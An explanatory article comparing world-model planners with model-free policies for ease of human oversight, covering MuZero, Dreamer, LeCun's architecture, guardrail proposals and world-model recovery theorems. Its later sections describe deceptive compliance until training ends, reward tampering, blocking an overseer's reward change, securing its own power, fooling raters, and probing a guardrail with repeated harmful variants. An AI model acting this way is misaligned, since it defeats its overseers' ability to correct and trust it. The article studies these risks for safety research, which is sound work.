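# Are planning agents with explicit world models easier to oversee than model-free policies?

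## What planning agents and reactive policies are, and what oversight asks of them

A planning agent is an AI system that chooses its actions by predicting the results of several possible courses of action and comparing them. A reactive policy goes straight from an observation to an action without comparing alternatives. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before each move is a planning agent. A neural network that converts a camera image into a steering angle is usually a reactive policy, although a large enough network may do some planning internally.

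Engineers choose between the two designs mostly for performance and cost, but the choice may also affect safety. People who run an AI system need to predict what it will do, find out why it did something, change it when it goes wrong, and estimate how it will behave in untested situations. A planner seems to give them more to work with because it produces predictions and scores before it acts, while a reactive policy produces only the action. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can understand the predictions and whether they determine what the agent does.

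### States, rewards and world models

Most research on both designs comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. The agent observes all or part of the state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. This definition includes rules that run a lengthy search before each action, but the term "reactive policy" excludes them.

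The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the agent tries to maximize r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1−γ). This number is called the effective horizon, and it is a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still count. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A value function estimates the discounted total of future rewards from a given state. In chess, the only reward may come at the end, for a win, but a middle-game position already has a value, which is how well the game is likely to turn out from there. The agent's objective is whatever it uses to score outcomes, whether that is a reward function, a learned estimate of reward or value, or a distance to some goal.

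A world model is a component that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write it in *World Models* as p(s′, o′, r | s, a), the probability of the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the present state s and the action a. Many people use the term more loosely, for any general-purpose simulator, and researchers dispute whether a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora qualifies. The narrow sense is the useful one for comparing planners with reactive policies, because a planner has to predict the result of each action it considers.

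*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) describes a model as reversible access to the environment. With a model, an agent can return to the same state repeatedly and try a different action each time. In the real world, it has to continue from wherever its last action left it, so a robot that has knocked over a vase cannot go back and try another route.

Designers who build a world model as a separate component know where it is. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, contrast this with the representations of the world that sometimes form inside a network trained for something else. Researchers have to look for those with probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept, such as the contents of a square on a game board, from the network's activations. The criteria Li and colleagues propose test only whether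 a network represents the current state of the world, so a network could meet them and still have no means of predicting what its actions would do.

### Training with a model and searching with one

Systems with a world model are usually called "model-based", but the term doesn't distinguish between using a world model in training and searching through predictions when choosing an action. Moerland and colleagues define model-based reinforcement learning as any method that uses a model and also learns a policy or value function for the whole range of states, so a method can qualify even if the agent doesn't use the model after training. This difference matters for someone supervising a running system, because only an agent that searches makes new predictions before each action. Four well-known systems show how these two uses can combine.

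MuZero, a DeepMind system introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), searches with a learned model made up of three functions. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value and a set of promising moves. MuZero searches over these predictions at every decision, simulating 800 continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, even though it had to learn the rules that AlphaZero was given.

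Dreamer, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data, trains with a world model but acts without searching. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the model generates imagined trajectories 16 steps long. From these, one network, the critic, learns to judge how good a state is, and another, the actor, learns which actions lead to good states. In the real environment, the agent samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning". The world model still runs, because the actor takes its summary of past observations as input, but the agent doesn't use it to compare possible futures. An agent can therefore learn all its behavior from a world model and still be a reactive policy when it acts.

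The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, is hard to classify because it behaves like a planner but was built without a world model or search procedure. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It is a stack of standard recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, and it repeats its internal computation several times before each action. They tested it mainly on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC solved 99 per cent of the test levels. It also handled unfamiliar layouts, learned from fairly little data, and solved considerably more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. Guez and colleagues took these as the characteristics of a planner and deliberately left open how the network worked internally.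 *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigates that question by examining the network itself.

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) has no world model and, as far as anyone has observed, no planning-like behaviour. Many copies of a policy act in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The learner also fits a value function, which predicts future reward but not future states. PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, belongs in the same category.

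| | Compares possible futures when it acts | Acts without comparing futures |
|---|---|---|
| **Training uses a world model** | MuZero: tree search over a learned model | Dreamer: an actor that learned from imagined trajectories |
| **Training uses no world model** | DRC: apparently, inside a network that nobody built to plan | IMPALA, PPO: a policy that learned from real experience |

The two agents in the bottom row learned by the same method, because Guez and colleagues trained DRC with IMPALA's learning algorithm. The agents differ in their networks and in what formed inside them. "Model-free" therefore describes how an agent learned, and an overseer who infers from the term that the agent does not plan may be wrong.

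MuZero's entry is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search in Atari games to a single simulation, which means acting directly on the policy network's output, MuZero still played well. They concluded that the policy network had learned much of what search provides. In Go, by contrast, longer searches kept improving MuZero's play. How much a planner's behaviour depends on search can evidently vary by task.

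### How a search picks an action

MuZero's tree search starts from the current state and grows a tree of possible continuations, one node at a time. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, and at every node it takes the action with the highest value of, roughly, Q + 1.25 × P × √N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average result the search has found so far for that action, P is the policy network's initial estimate of how promising it is, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries at that node. The formula favours actions that have done well but gives a bonus to those with few tries, so that the search does not settle too soon. At the edge of the tree, the simulation adds one new node, gets a value for it from the network, and uses that value to update the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the agent picks an immediate action with probability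 proportional to the number of times the search tried it.

Sampling-based model-predictive control is more common in robotics, where actions are continuous quantities, such as motor torques, that are hard to represent as a tree of separate choices. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, perhaps 500, each 20 steps long. It runs each sequence through the world model and ranks the sequences by total predicted reward. A common refinement, the cross-entropy method, takes the best-scoring tenth or so, draws a new batch close to them, and repeats this a few times. The agent then carries out only the first action of the top-ranked sequence, observes the actual result, and plans again from there.

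A rollout is one imagined sequence of actions and predicted states. An overseer would hope to read rollouts to learn what the agent will do, but the agent may drop its current plan when it searches again at the next step. Rollouts are also not always legible. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require MuZero's hidden states to match real states of the game, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, so a MuZero rollout is a series of lists of numbers whose meaning is internal to the network.

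The search horizon is a further limit. MuZero uses a discount factor of 0.997 in Atari, which makes the effective horizon about 333 steps. Each of its 50 simulations adds one node to the search tree, so the search could look at most 50 steps ahead, even if every simulation extended the same line of play. If rewards arrived evenly, those 50 steps would hold about 14 per cent of the discounted total. The other 86 per cent would enter the decision through the value function, as a single number estimated without a rollout.

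### Two levers

An example shows the difference between planning and relying on stored values. An agent has two levers: A delivers food, worth 1, and B delivers sugar water, worth 0.6. After long training, the agent reliably presses A, but then food becomes worthless.

Suppose a planner stores what each lever delivers separately from what each delivery is worth. If someone changes the worth of food to 0, the planner computes 0 for lever A and 0.6 for lever B at its next decision. It then presses B, without having pressed A again.

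An agent with cached values stores only one number per lever, an estimate of the reward for pressing it: 1 for A and 0.6 for B. It corrects an estimate only after a press, by moving it a fixed fraction (the learning rate) of the way towards the reward it just received. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press multiplies the estimate for A by 0.9. The estimate falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 and then 0.590, so the agent switches to B after five unrewarded presses. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would switch after 51. If the agent gets no feedback, the estimate stays at 1 and the agent keeps choosing A indefinitely. Psychologists use a test of this kind, outcome devaluation, to tell habits from goal-directed behaviour in animals.

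The planner's advantage here comes from keeping its predictions of what will happen separate from the values it assigns to outcomes, and not every planner does so. MuZero predicts reward and value with networks fitted to past experience. Those networks would keep scoring lever A at 1 until training on new data changed them, and the search would keep choosing it. Dreamer falls in between. Once someone had corrected its reward predictor, the actor could relearn from imagined presses without touching the real lever, but the agent would still press A until that retraining finished.

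The kind of change also matters. Suppose food keeps its value but someone disconnects lever A. The planner's world model still predicts that pressing A will produce food, so the planner keeps pressing it until observation corrects the model. This may take at least as many presses as the cached agent needs.

### Model exploitation and goal misgeneralization

The levers also illustrate two failures that recur in the research. Suppose the planner has never pressed both levers together, and its world model wrongly predicts that doing so will produce three portions of food. In reality, pressing both jams the mechanism. The planner will press both anyway, because the mistaken prediction has the highest score. The first failure, called model exploitation, is choosing actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. It doesn't require any intention to cheat, since a search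 for the highest predicted score tends to find the model's overestimates. An agent such as IMPALA has no world model to exploit. Dreamer has one, and although it does not search when it acts, its actor could develop the same fault during training because it learns from the world model's predictions.

Goal misgeneralization is a different failure from model exploitation. Suppose lever A, which gives food, was always on the left during training. The agent may have learned to go for the left lever. When someone swaps the levers, it still goes left and gets sugar water instead. The agent is as skilled as before, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only while the levers stayed where they were. A reactive policy can fail this way, and so can a planner whose learned reward model gives a high score to "left lever pressed" instead of "food obtained". A perfect world model would not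 prevent this failure, although it would eliminate model exploitation.

### The four parts of oversight

In this comparison, overseeing an agent means being able to predict its behaviour, audit the reasons for that behaviour, correct it, and know how the agent will act in new situations. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another, so "easier to oversee" needs a separate definition for each.

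Prediction is the simplest to measure. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five actions in Sokoban, giving credit only when all five were right, and to predict whether the agent would step on a marked tile within five moves. In one condition the predictor received only the current state and action, and in another it also received the agent's internals, such as its rollouts or activations. "Easier to predict" can mean greater accuracy without the internals, for the same number of observations, or a larger gain in accuracy from adding them. Only the first is useful to an overseer who has no access to the internals, and a planner could be harder to predict without them but easier to predict with them.

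Auditing means establishing why the agent acted as it did, and it is easier when the overseer can find the true reasons with less work. A rollout that ends in a high score may not explain the agent's choice, because the policy network might have made the same choice without it. MuZero's results with a single simulation suggest this can happen. The overseer can test the explanation by changing the predicted outcome or its score and checking whether the agent then acts differently. Similarly, if a concept that a probe finds in a reactive network explains the behaviour, altering the activations that encode it should change the behaviour.

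Ease of correction depends on how much feedback it takes to change what the agent does, and how much else changes along the way. In the lever example, the planner needed one altered number, while the cached agent needed five presses. Each press is a real action, and in a factory or on a road the overseer may not be able to allow five. Altering the value placed on food changes every plan that involves food, which may be what the overseer wants or may be far too much. Retraining a network to stop one behaviour can also disturb unrelated ones.

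The last ability, knowing how the agent will act in new situations, differs from ordinary prediction because the overseer has no record of similar cases to learn from. Unseen Sokoban levels from the same generator are a mild example, and levels with a changed rule would be a stronger one. A design is easier to oversee in this respect if forecasts of its behaviour stay more accurate as situations become less like training. Suppose a third lever appears and delivers juice worth 0.8. Anyone who can read the planner's model and objective can work out what it will do, whereas the cached agent has no estimate for the new lever, so its behaviour depends on the default its designers chose. If the planner's model is wrong about the third lever, the overseer may still correctly forecast that the planner will press it but be wrong about the result.

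All of these comparisons are fair only between agents of similar ability, and matching ability is hard because swapping one design for the other may also change the agent's skill. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training with a model-free method in the game Ms. Pac-Man and removed the search, keeping network size and the amount of training the same. The resulting agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Differences in skill matter because a weak agent that keeps running into the same wall is easy to predict for reasons that have little to do with planning.

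## The arguments that planners are easier or harder to oversee

The main argument that planners are easier to oversee is that their world model, objective and search procedure are separate. The argument assumes that an overseer can inspect and edit each part without affecting the others, and that together the parts determine what the agent does. If so, an overseer can trace each action to a predicted result that scored higher than the alternatives. A reactive policy may encode both its knowledge and its aims in the same weights, so an overseer has no obvious place to look for either.

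Suppose a delivery robot that plans with a world model drives across a flower bed. The route across takes 20 seconds, the path around takes 30, and the objective subtracts one point per second. The overseer reads the robot's rollouts. If they show the flowers unharmed, the world model is wrong and needs better data. If they show crushed flowers but the objective subtracts nothing for them, the overseer can add a 15-point penalty, and the route across then scores −35 against −30 for the path around. If the search never considered the path around, it needs more time. A reactive policy has no rollouts, so its overseer would have to retrain it without knowing why it drove across the flower bed.

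### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI, which he proposed in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) divides the agent into modules. Perception estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts future states, the cost module computes "discomfort", and the actor searches for the action sequence that minimizes it. The agent also has a short-term memory and a configurator that sets up the other modules for each task.

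The cost module is meant to keep the agent under control. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it has two components. The intrinsic cost measures immediate harms, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a behavioural constraint. Engineers hard-wire it, and training cannot change it. The second component, a trainable critic, predicts future intrinsic cost. The safety argument is that the agent takes only actions predicted to keep the cost low, and engineers define that cost. For this to work, the cost has to capture what the engineers want, and the critic has to predict it correctly in unfamiliar situations.

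The fixed cost also makes the agent harder to correct. LeCun's 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be closed to both learning and "external modifications", as Byrnes (2023) reports in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. This would stop the delivery robot's penalty for crushed flowers from drifting, but it would also stop an overseer from raising the penalty from 0 to 15. LeCun does let the configurator modulate the cost to produce different behaviour at different times. An overseer could make corrections through the configurator, but would then have to audit it as well.

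LeCun's statements in 2026 are mostly about control in general. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained the agents. At a meeting in Seoul later that month, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*. The remark about architecture fits his case for objective-driven AI, but a leaky sandbox is a containment fault that would matter just as much for a planner as for a reactive policy.

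### Keeping the parts separate

Designers can make the world model, the objective and the search separate components, but training can blur the boundaries between them in several ways. This is probably the weakest point in the argument that planners are easier to oversee.

A world model may encode part of the objective. MuZero's model was trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, so it didn't have to represent anything irrelevant to those predictions. If the delivery robot's model were trained this way on delivery times alone, it might not represent flowers. The overseer could add a penalty for crushing them, but none of the model's rollouts would trigger it.

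A fixed objective can also come to measure something different. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is computed from the state that the perception module produces or the world model predicts, and both modules learn. Suppose the seventh number in the state encodes the distance to the nearest person, and the cost rises as that number falls. If further training makes the seventh number encode something else, the same formula no longer protects people. Engineers could freeze the perception module, which would stop it improving, or update the cost to match, in which case the cost would no longer be immutable.

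Learned shortcuts cause a similar problem. If someone edits the objective, a critic or policy network trained under the old one does not change until someone retrains it. The architecture in LeCun's 2022 paper also includes a policy module that learns to reproduce the results of planning, so that the agent can carry out familiar tasks as a reactive policy, without a search.

Designers can try to prevent these problems, for example by training the world model only to predict observations and retraining the critic after every change to the objective. They can also test whether the world model is separate from the objective by editing the objective and checking that the world model's predictions stay the same.

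### World models as guardrails

Two other proposals use an explicit world model to check an agent rather than to run it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a system with three components: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI could be a planner or a reactive policy. Overseers would rely on the proof, so they would not need to understand the AI's reasons.

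The proof covers only what the model describes, and mathematicians have studied how far guarantees still hold when a model contains errors. Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can build a model that is both good enough to check a very capable AI and clear enough to trust. Its defenders reply that the model has to predict only the quantities in the specification. For example, proving that a program never sends data outside an approved channel doesn't require a model of everyone who uses the program. This reply is convincing for narrow properties like that one, but much weaker for a specification such as "causes no serious harm to people", because almost anything might affect whether harm occurs.

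Yoshua Bengio, who is far more worried about AI than LeCun, wants a predictor that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance were too high. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

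Bengio wants the predictor to consider every plausible theory, weighted by how well each is supported. Suppose an action is blocked if its estimated risk exceeds 1 per cent. One theory has a 70 per cent weight and implies a risk of 0.1 per cent, while another has a 30 per cent weight and implies a risk of 20 per cent. A system that used only the more heavily weighted theory would allow the action, but the weighted average is about 6 per cent, so a system that used both would block it. Sceptics answer that this helps only if at least one of the theories accounts for the danger. If all of them are based on the same misleading pattern in the data, averaging them will not correct the error.

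An agent can also get a harmful action past a guardrail by trying repeatedly. If the predictor wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful variants has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An agent that revises its proposals until one passes is in effect searching for the predictor's mistakes, so the guardrail needs a limit on attempts or an alarm after repeated refusals.

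### A better model with the wrong goal

The most important argument against planners concerns mistaken objectives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a planner with a learned world model and a learned reward model. Improving the world model should make the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the improvement can make the outcome worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

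Suppose a harmful plan has five steps and succeeds only if the world model predicts every step correctly. At 80 per cent accuracy per step, the plan succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it succeeds about 95 per cent of the time, so the expected harm nearly triples. If the planner had the right objective, the same gain in accuracy would nearly triple the expected benefit. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often learned objectives are wrong in ways that matter. Researchers have begun to measure this in experiments on goal misgeneralization.

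Supporters of planners can correctly reply that overseers at least know where a biased reward model is. But this may not help much, because knowing which network computes the score doesn't tell an overseer what will score highly in untested states. Ngo and colleagues use PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer that searches over action sequences at every step, as an example of an agent whose goals should be easy to identify. Even for PlaNet, they note that it is unclear which representations the agent learned.

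The wrong-goal argument also applies to some agents without an explicit world model. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as planning towards a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A single model-free network could do this internally, as DRC appears to. Ngo and colleagues also mention a car-racing experiment in which agents learned to predict the results of actions as a by-product of model-free training. Highly capable policies may have to contain a world model. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) discusses a proof of this for agents that perform well on a rich enough family of multi-step goals. The wrong-goal argument is therefore a reason to prefer a model-free policy only if that policy doesn't plan internally.

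Long-range planning may also hide a wrong goal from tests. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy whose internal goal differs from the reward its trainers use. If it plans only for the short term, it acts on its own goal and gets a low reward, so training changes it. If it plans far ahead, it may behave as its trainers want until training ends, and so keep its goal.

The discount factor γ determines whether the agent scores higher by acting on its own goal immediately or by waiting until training ends. If each step of acting on that goal is worth 1 to the agent, acting immediately earns 1 in total, because training then removes the goal. Waiting ten steps and then acting on it indefinitely is worth γ¹⁰/(1−γ), which is 0.002 when γ is 0.5 and about 90 when γ is 0.99, so only the far-sighted agent waits. The argument assumes that the agent can predict how training will change it and can tell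 when training is over. An explicit planner is easier to oversee in this respect because its designers can read and shorten its horizon and check whether its world model covers the training process, whereas planning that arises inside a network has no horizon setting to read or change.

### Strategies that nobody foresaw

People use search because it finds solutions they would have missed, and some of those solutions will be unwelcome. Reactive policies find loopholes too. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy trained to grasp a ball that instead learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, which made human raters think it had succeeded. But a reactive policy finds loopholes by trial and error during training, when its developers have a chance to notice them, whereas a planner can work out a new one after deployment and exploit it on the first attempt.

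Byrnes applies this worry to LeCun's design. The 2022 paper suggests building in a liking for human company and for the joy of people nearby, but doesn't explain how. Byrnes supposes that engineers would ask people to rate video frames for these qualities, train a network to reproduce the ratings, and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Freezing the network would prevent drift but also preserve its errors, so the planner would search for whatever the network rated most highly, including things it rated highly by mistake. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI that edits films discovers odd textures to which the network mistakenly gives extreme scores.

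The critic has the same weakness, and a wider search makes it worse. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the critic's estimates of them have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-rated of 10 plans will look better than it is by about 1.5, and the top-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2. Designers can reduce the problem by searching less or by penalizing plans unlike anything in the training data, but either measure also rules out some of the good plans the search was meant to find.

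Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI if someone worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost, but considers that an open technical problem. This seems fair, since the design gives engineers a place to specify what they want but still requires them to know what to specify.

### Reward tampering and resistance to correction

An agent that can affect the world may be able to affect the process that computes its reward. Ngo and colleagues point out that such tampering can earn a high score under any reward function. Writing a better reward function therefore does not remove the incentive to tamper. A planner could predict the benefit of tampering without having tried it.

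Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues reply in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the planner should score imagined futures with its current reward function, even when the future includes a change to that function. Suppose the delivery robot can deliver ten parcels in a day, at one point each, or deliver nine and use the time saved to rewrite its software so that each of the nine earns 100 points. A planner that maximizes the reward it expects to receive will tamper, because 900 points is more than 10. A planner that scores both futures with its current function will leave the software alone, because nine parcels earn fewer points than ten. The method suits planners because they score predicted states before acting. An ordinary model-free agent learns from whatever reward it receives, including reward it has tampered with.

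But this solution also gives the robot a reason to protect its current reward function. Suppose the overseer intends to switch the robot from parcels to letters at midday. If the robot predicts that it will obey the new function, it expects to deliver only five parcels. If it can block the switch by making one fewer delivery, it expects to deliver nine, so it blocks the switch. Everitt and colleagues consider a robot that plans as if its current function will guide all its later actions. That robot expects to deliver ten parcels if it leaves the overseer alone and nine if it interferes, so it has no reason to interfere. However, it may start a long parcel round that the switch will cut short.

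Scoring with the current function also doesn't stop the robot from fooling its sensors. If the function counts parcels in a camera image, a photograph of parcels in front of the lens will also score well. Scoring the predicted state of the world instead of the predicted image fixes this, but it requires a world model that represents parcels reliably.

Resistance to correction is one case of a wider pattern, often called instrumental convergence, in which agents with many different goals benefit from staying in operation, gathering resources and preventing changes to those goals. Byrnes gives the example of a robot that LeCun's intrinsic cost penalizes for a low battery. If the robot predicts that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing the battery term would not solve the problem, since many useful goals have similar effects. Ngo and colleagues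 cite theorems showing that optimal policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards states that keep many options open. The theorems apply to optimal policies however an agent arrives at them, so they give no reason to think that an equally capable reactive policy would be safer.

### Unreadable models and untested claims

An overseer who can find the world model may still be unable to read it. LeCun's recent work makes this more likely. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) argues that a system should not try to predict video pixel by pixel, because too many details are unpredictable. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns an abstract representation that leaves those details out, and makes its predictions within that representation. This may well produce better plans. But a person can watch a rollout of predicted images,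 while a rollout in an abstract representation needs a decoder or probes to interpret it, and the details left out may include some that matter to the overseer.

Even when engineers cannot interpret a world model's states, they can find where the model is unreliable by comparing each state it predicts with the state estimated from perception a moment later. This gives world models an advantage for oversight over reactive policies, which make no such predictions to check.

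Papers on model-based agents often claim, without testing it, that these agents are easier to oversee. *DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, 2025) presents a simulated ground vehicle that explores using a world model trained on laser distance scans. According to the paper, developers of model-based agents can visualize the model's predictions, trace a failure to the model or the policy, collect data to fix a specific weakness, and step in when predictions look unrealistic. It describes model-free policies as "largely black boxes". The main results are about 90 per cent fewer interactions with the environment, 45 per cent more efficient exploration and 50 to 75 per cent fewer collisions. None of these measures whether a person could more easily predict the vehicle's behaviour, diagnose its failures or correct it.

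The vehicle is also a poor example of the advantages on the list. Like Dreamer, it acts through a policy network trained on experience simulated by its world model, so a picture of the model's predictions may not explain why the vehicle turned left. Chakraborty concedes that the learned approach "sacrifices interpretability" compared with classical navigation software, which has separate modules for mapping, localization and planning.

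## What has been proved about world models and their errors

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, even if its policy is reactive. It also shows how an outsider can recover the model by asking the agent to choose between goals.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

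The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities of an action's results must depend only on the current state and stay fixed over time. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning it chooses each action based on the goal and what has happened so far.

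For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − f) times the best chance any policy could achieve, where f is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with f = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem places no conditions on the agent's training or architecture.

Suppose that when a delivery robot presses a call button, the lift arrives within a minute 70 per cent of the time. An auditor wants to recover that figure from the robot's policy, and gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can flash a green light and then press the button ten times, succeeding if the lift arrives within a minute at most k times. Or it can flash a red light and then press the button ten times, succeeding if the lift arrives within a minute more than k times. The robot can't influence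 the lift, so it does best by choosing the more likely result, and the colour it flashes shows which result that is.

When k is 6, the "at most" option has a 35 per cent chance of success, so a perfect robot flashes red. When k is 7, the chance rises to 62 per cent and the robot flashes green. The auditor sees the switch at 7, subtracts a half and divides by ten to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 presses, the switch would come at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. The robot never has to press the button, because the auditor only needs to see its first action.

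The estimate is less precise when the robot is less competent. With f = 0.5, the robot may commit to the less likely option as long as that option is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75.

Richens and colleagues prove that, for a transition with true probability p, the error is at most √(2p(1−p)/((n−1)(1−f))), where n is the goal's depth and f is the agent's failure rate. Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, because the flash is one sub-goal and each press adds two. For the lift, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.046 at depth 201. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 201 has the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 21, so even modest success at very long goals requires fairly accurate knowledge.

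The bound is much less useful for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, or three times p. An auditor could recover a good model of common events and still miss a rare accident completely.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are exempt. A robot choosing between two lifts for a single trip needs to know which is more likely to be prompt, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals gives no bounds on the transition probabilities.

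They also tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then queried them with increasingly deep goals. For the most experienced agents, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For the least experienced, it only fell from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because deeper goals can't reveal information that the agent hasn't learned. The procedure still worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption.

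However, these agents were planners that each learned an explicit world model and used it to answer the questions, although the recovery procedure was given only the answers. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test the procedure on a large network that learned without an explicit world model, which is the more interesting case for oversight.

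### What an auditor could and could not learn

The theorem weakens one argument for explicit planners. If a reactive policy is competent at goals that take many steps, an overseer can in principle extract a world model from it without seeing its weights, and use that model to check the likely results of the policy's actions. Richens and colleagues suggest overseeing agents this way when they know more about their environment than their supervisors do.

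But the extracted model doesn't show which goals the agent would pursue on its own, because the auditor supplies the goals and recovers only the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Someone with a perfect model of the lift would still not know whether the robot would deliver parcels or ride up and down all day if no one gave it a goal.

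The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan, only that the policy contains that knowledge. The estimates describe the real environment, whereas an auditor may be more interested in the agent's mistakes about it. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's beliefs if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to those beliefs, but this result assumes that the agent has a world model.

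The number of questions an auditor would have to ask is probably the biggest practical obstacle. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) puts the number of diagnostic goals at roughly the number of attempts per goal, times the number of actions, times the square of the number of states. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so with 100 attempts per goal an auditor would need about 200,000 questions. A binary search for each switch would cut this to about 14,000. But a warehouse described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and therefore about 10¹⁸ combinations for every action. The auditor could ask only about the transitions that matter, but would have to know which they were. The agent would also have to accept strange goals about lifts being prompt at most six times in ten, and most robots could not do that.

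*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the selective approach. It proves that no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth for a suboptimal deterministic policy that looks only at the current state. The paper therefore certifies one transition at a time, which would let an auditor concentrate on the few steps that decide whether a task succeeds, such as logging in to a website. However, its algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so an auditor can use it to check what an agent knows only where the auditor already knows that probability.

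Real agents rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. But the goals in this proof refer to the true states, so an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could act optimally without knowing the underlying world. Nayebi finds that when different hidden states look the same, good performance no longer reveals the transition probabilities, although it does require the agent to remember whatever its predictions depend on.

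Nayebi also shows that we can't, in general, use a recovered model to work out what would have happened on a particular occasion, which accident investigators often want to know. Suppose the robot took the stairs and dropped a parcel. The model may give the chance of dropping a parcel in the lift, but this doesn't settle whether the robot would have dropped that parcel if it had taken the lift that day.

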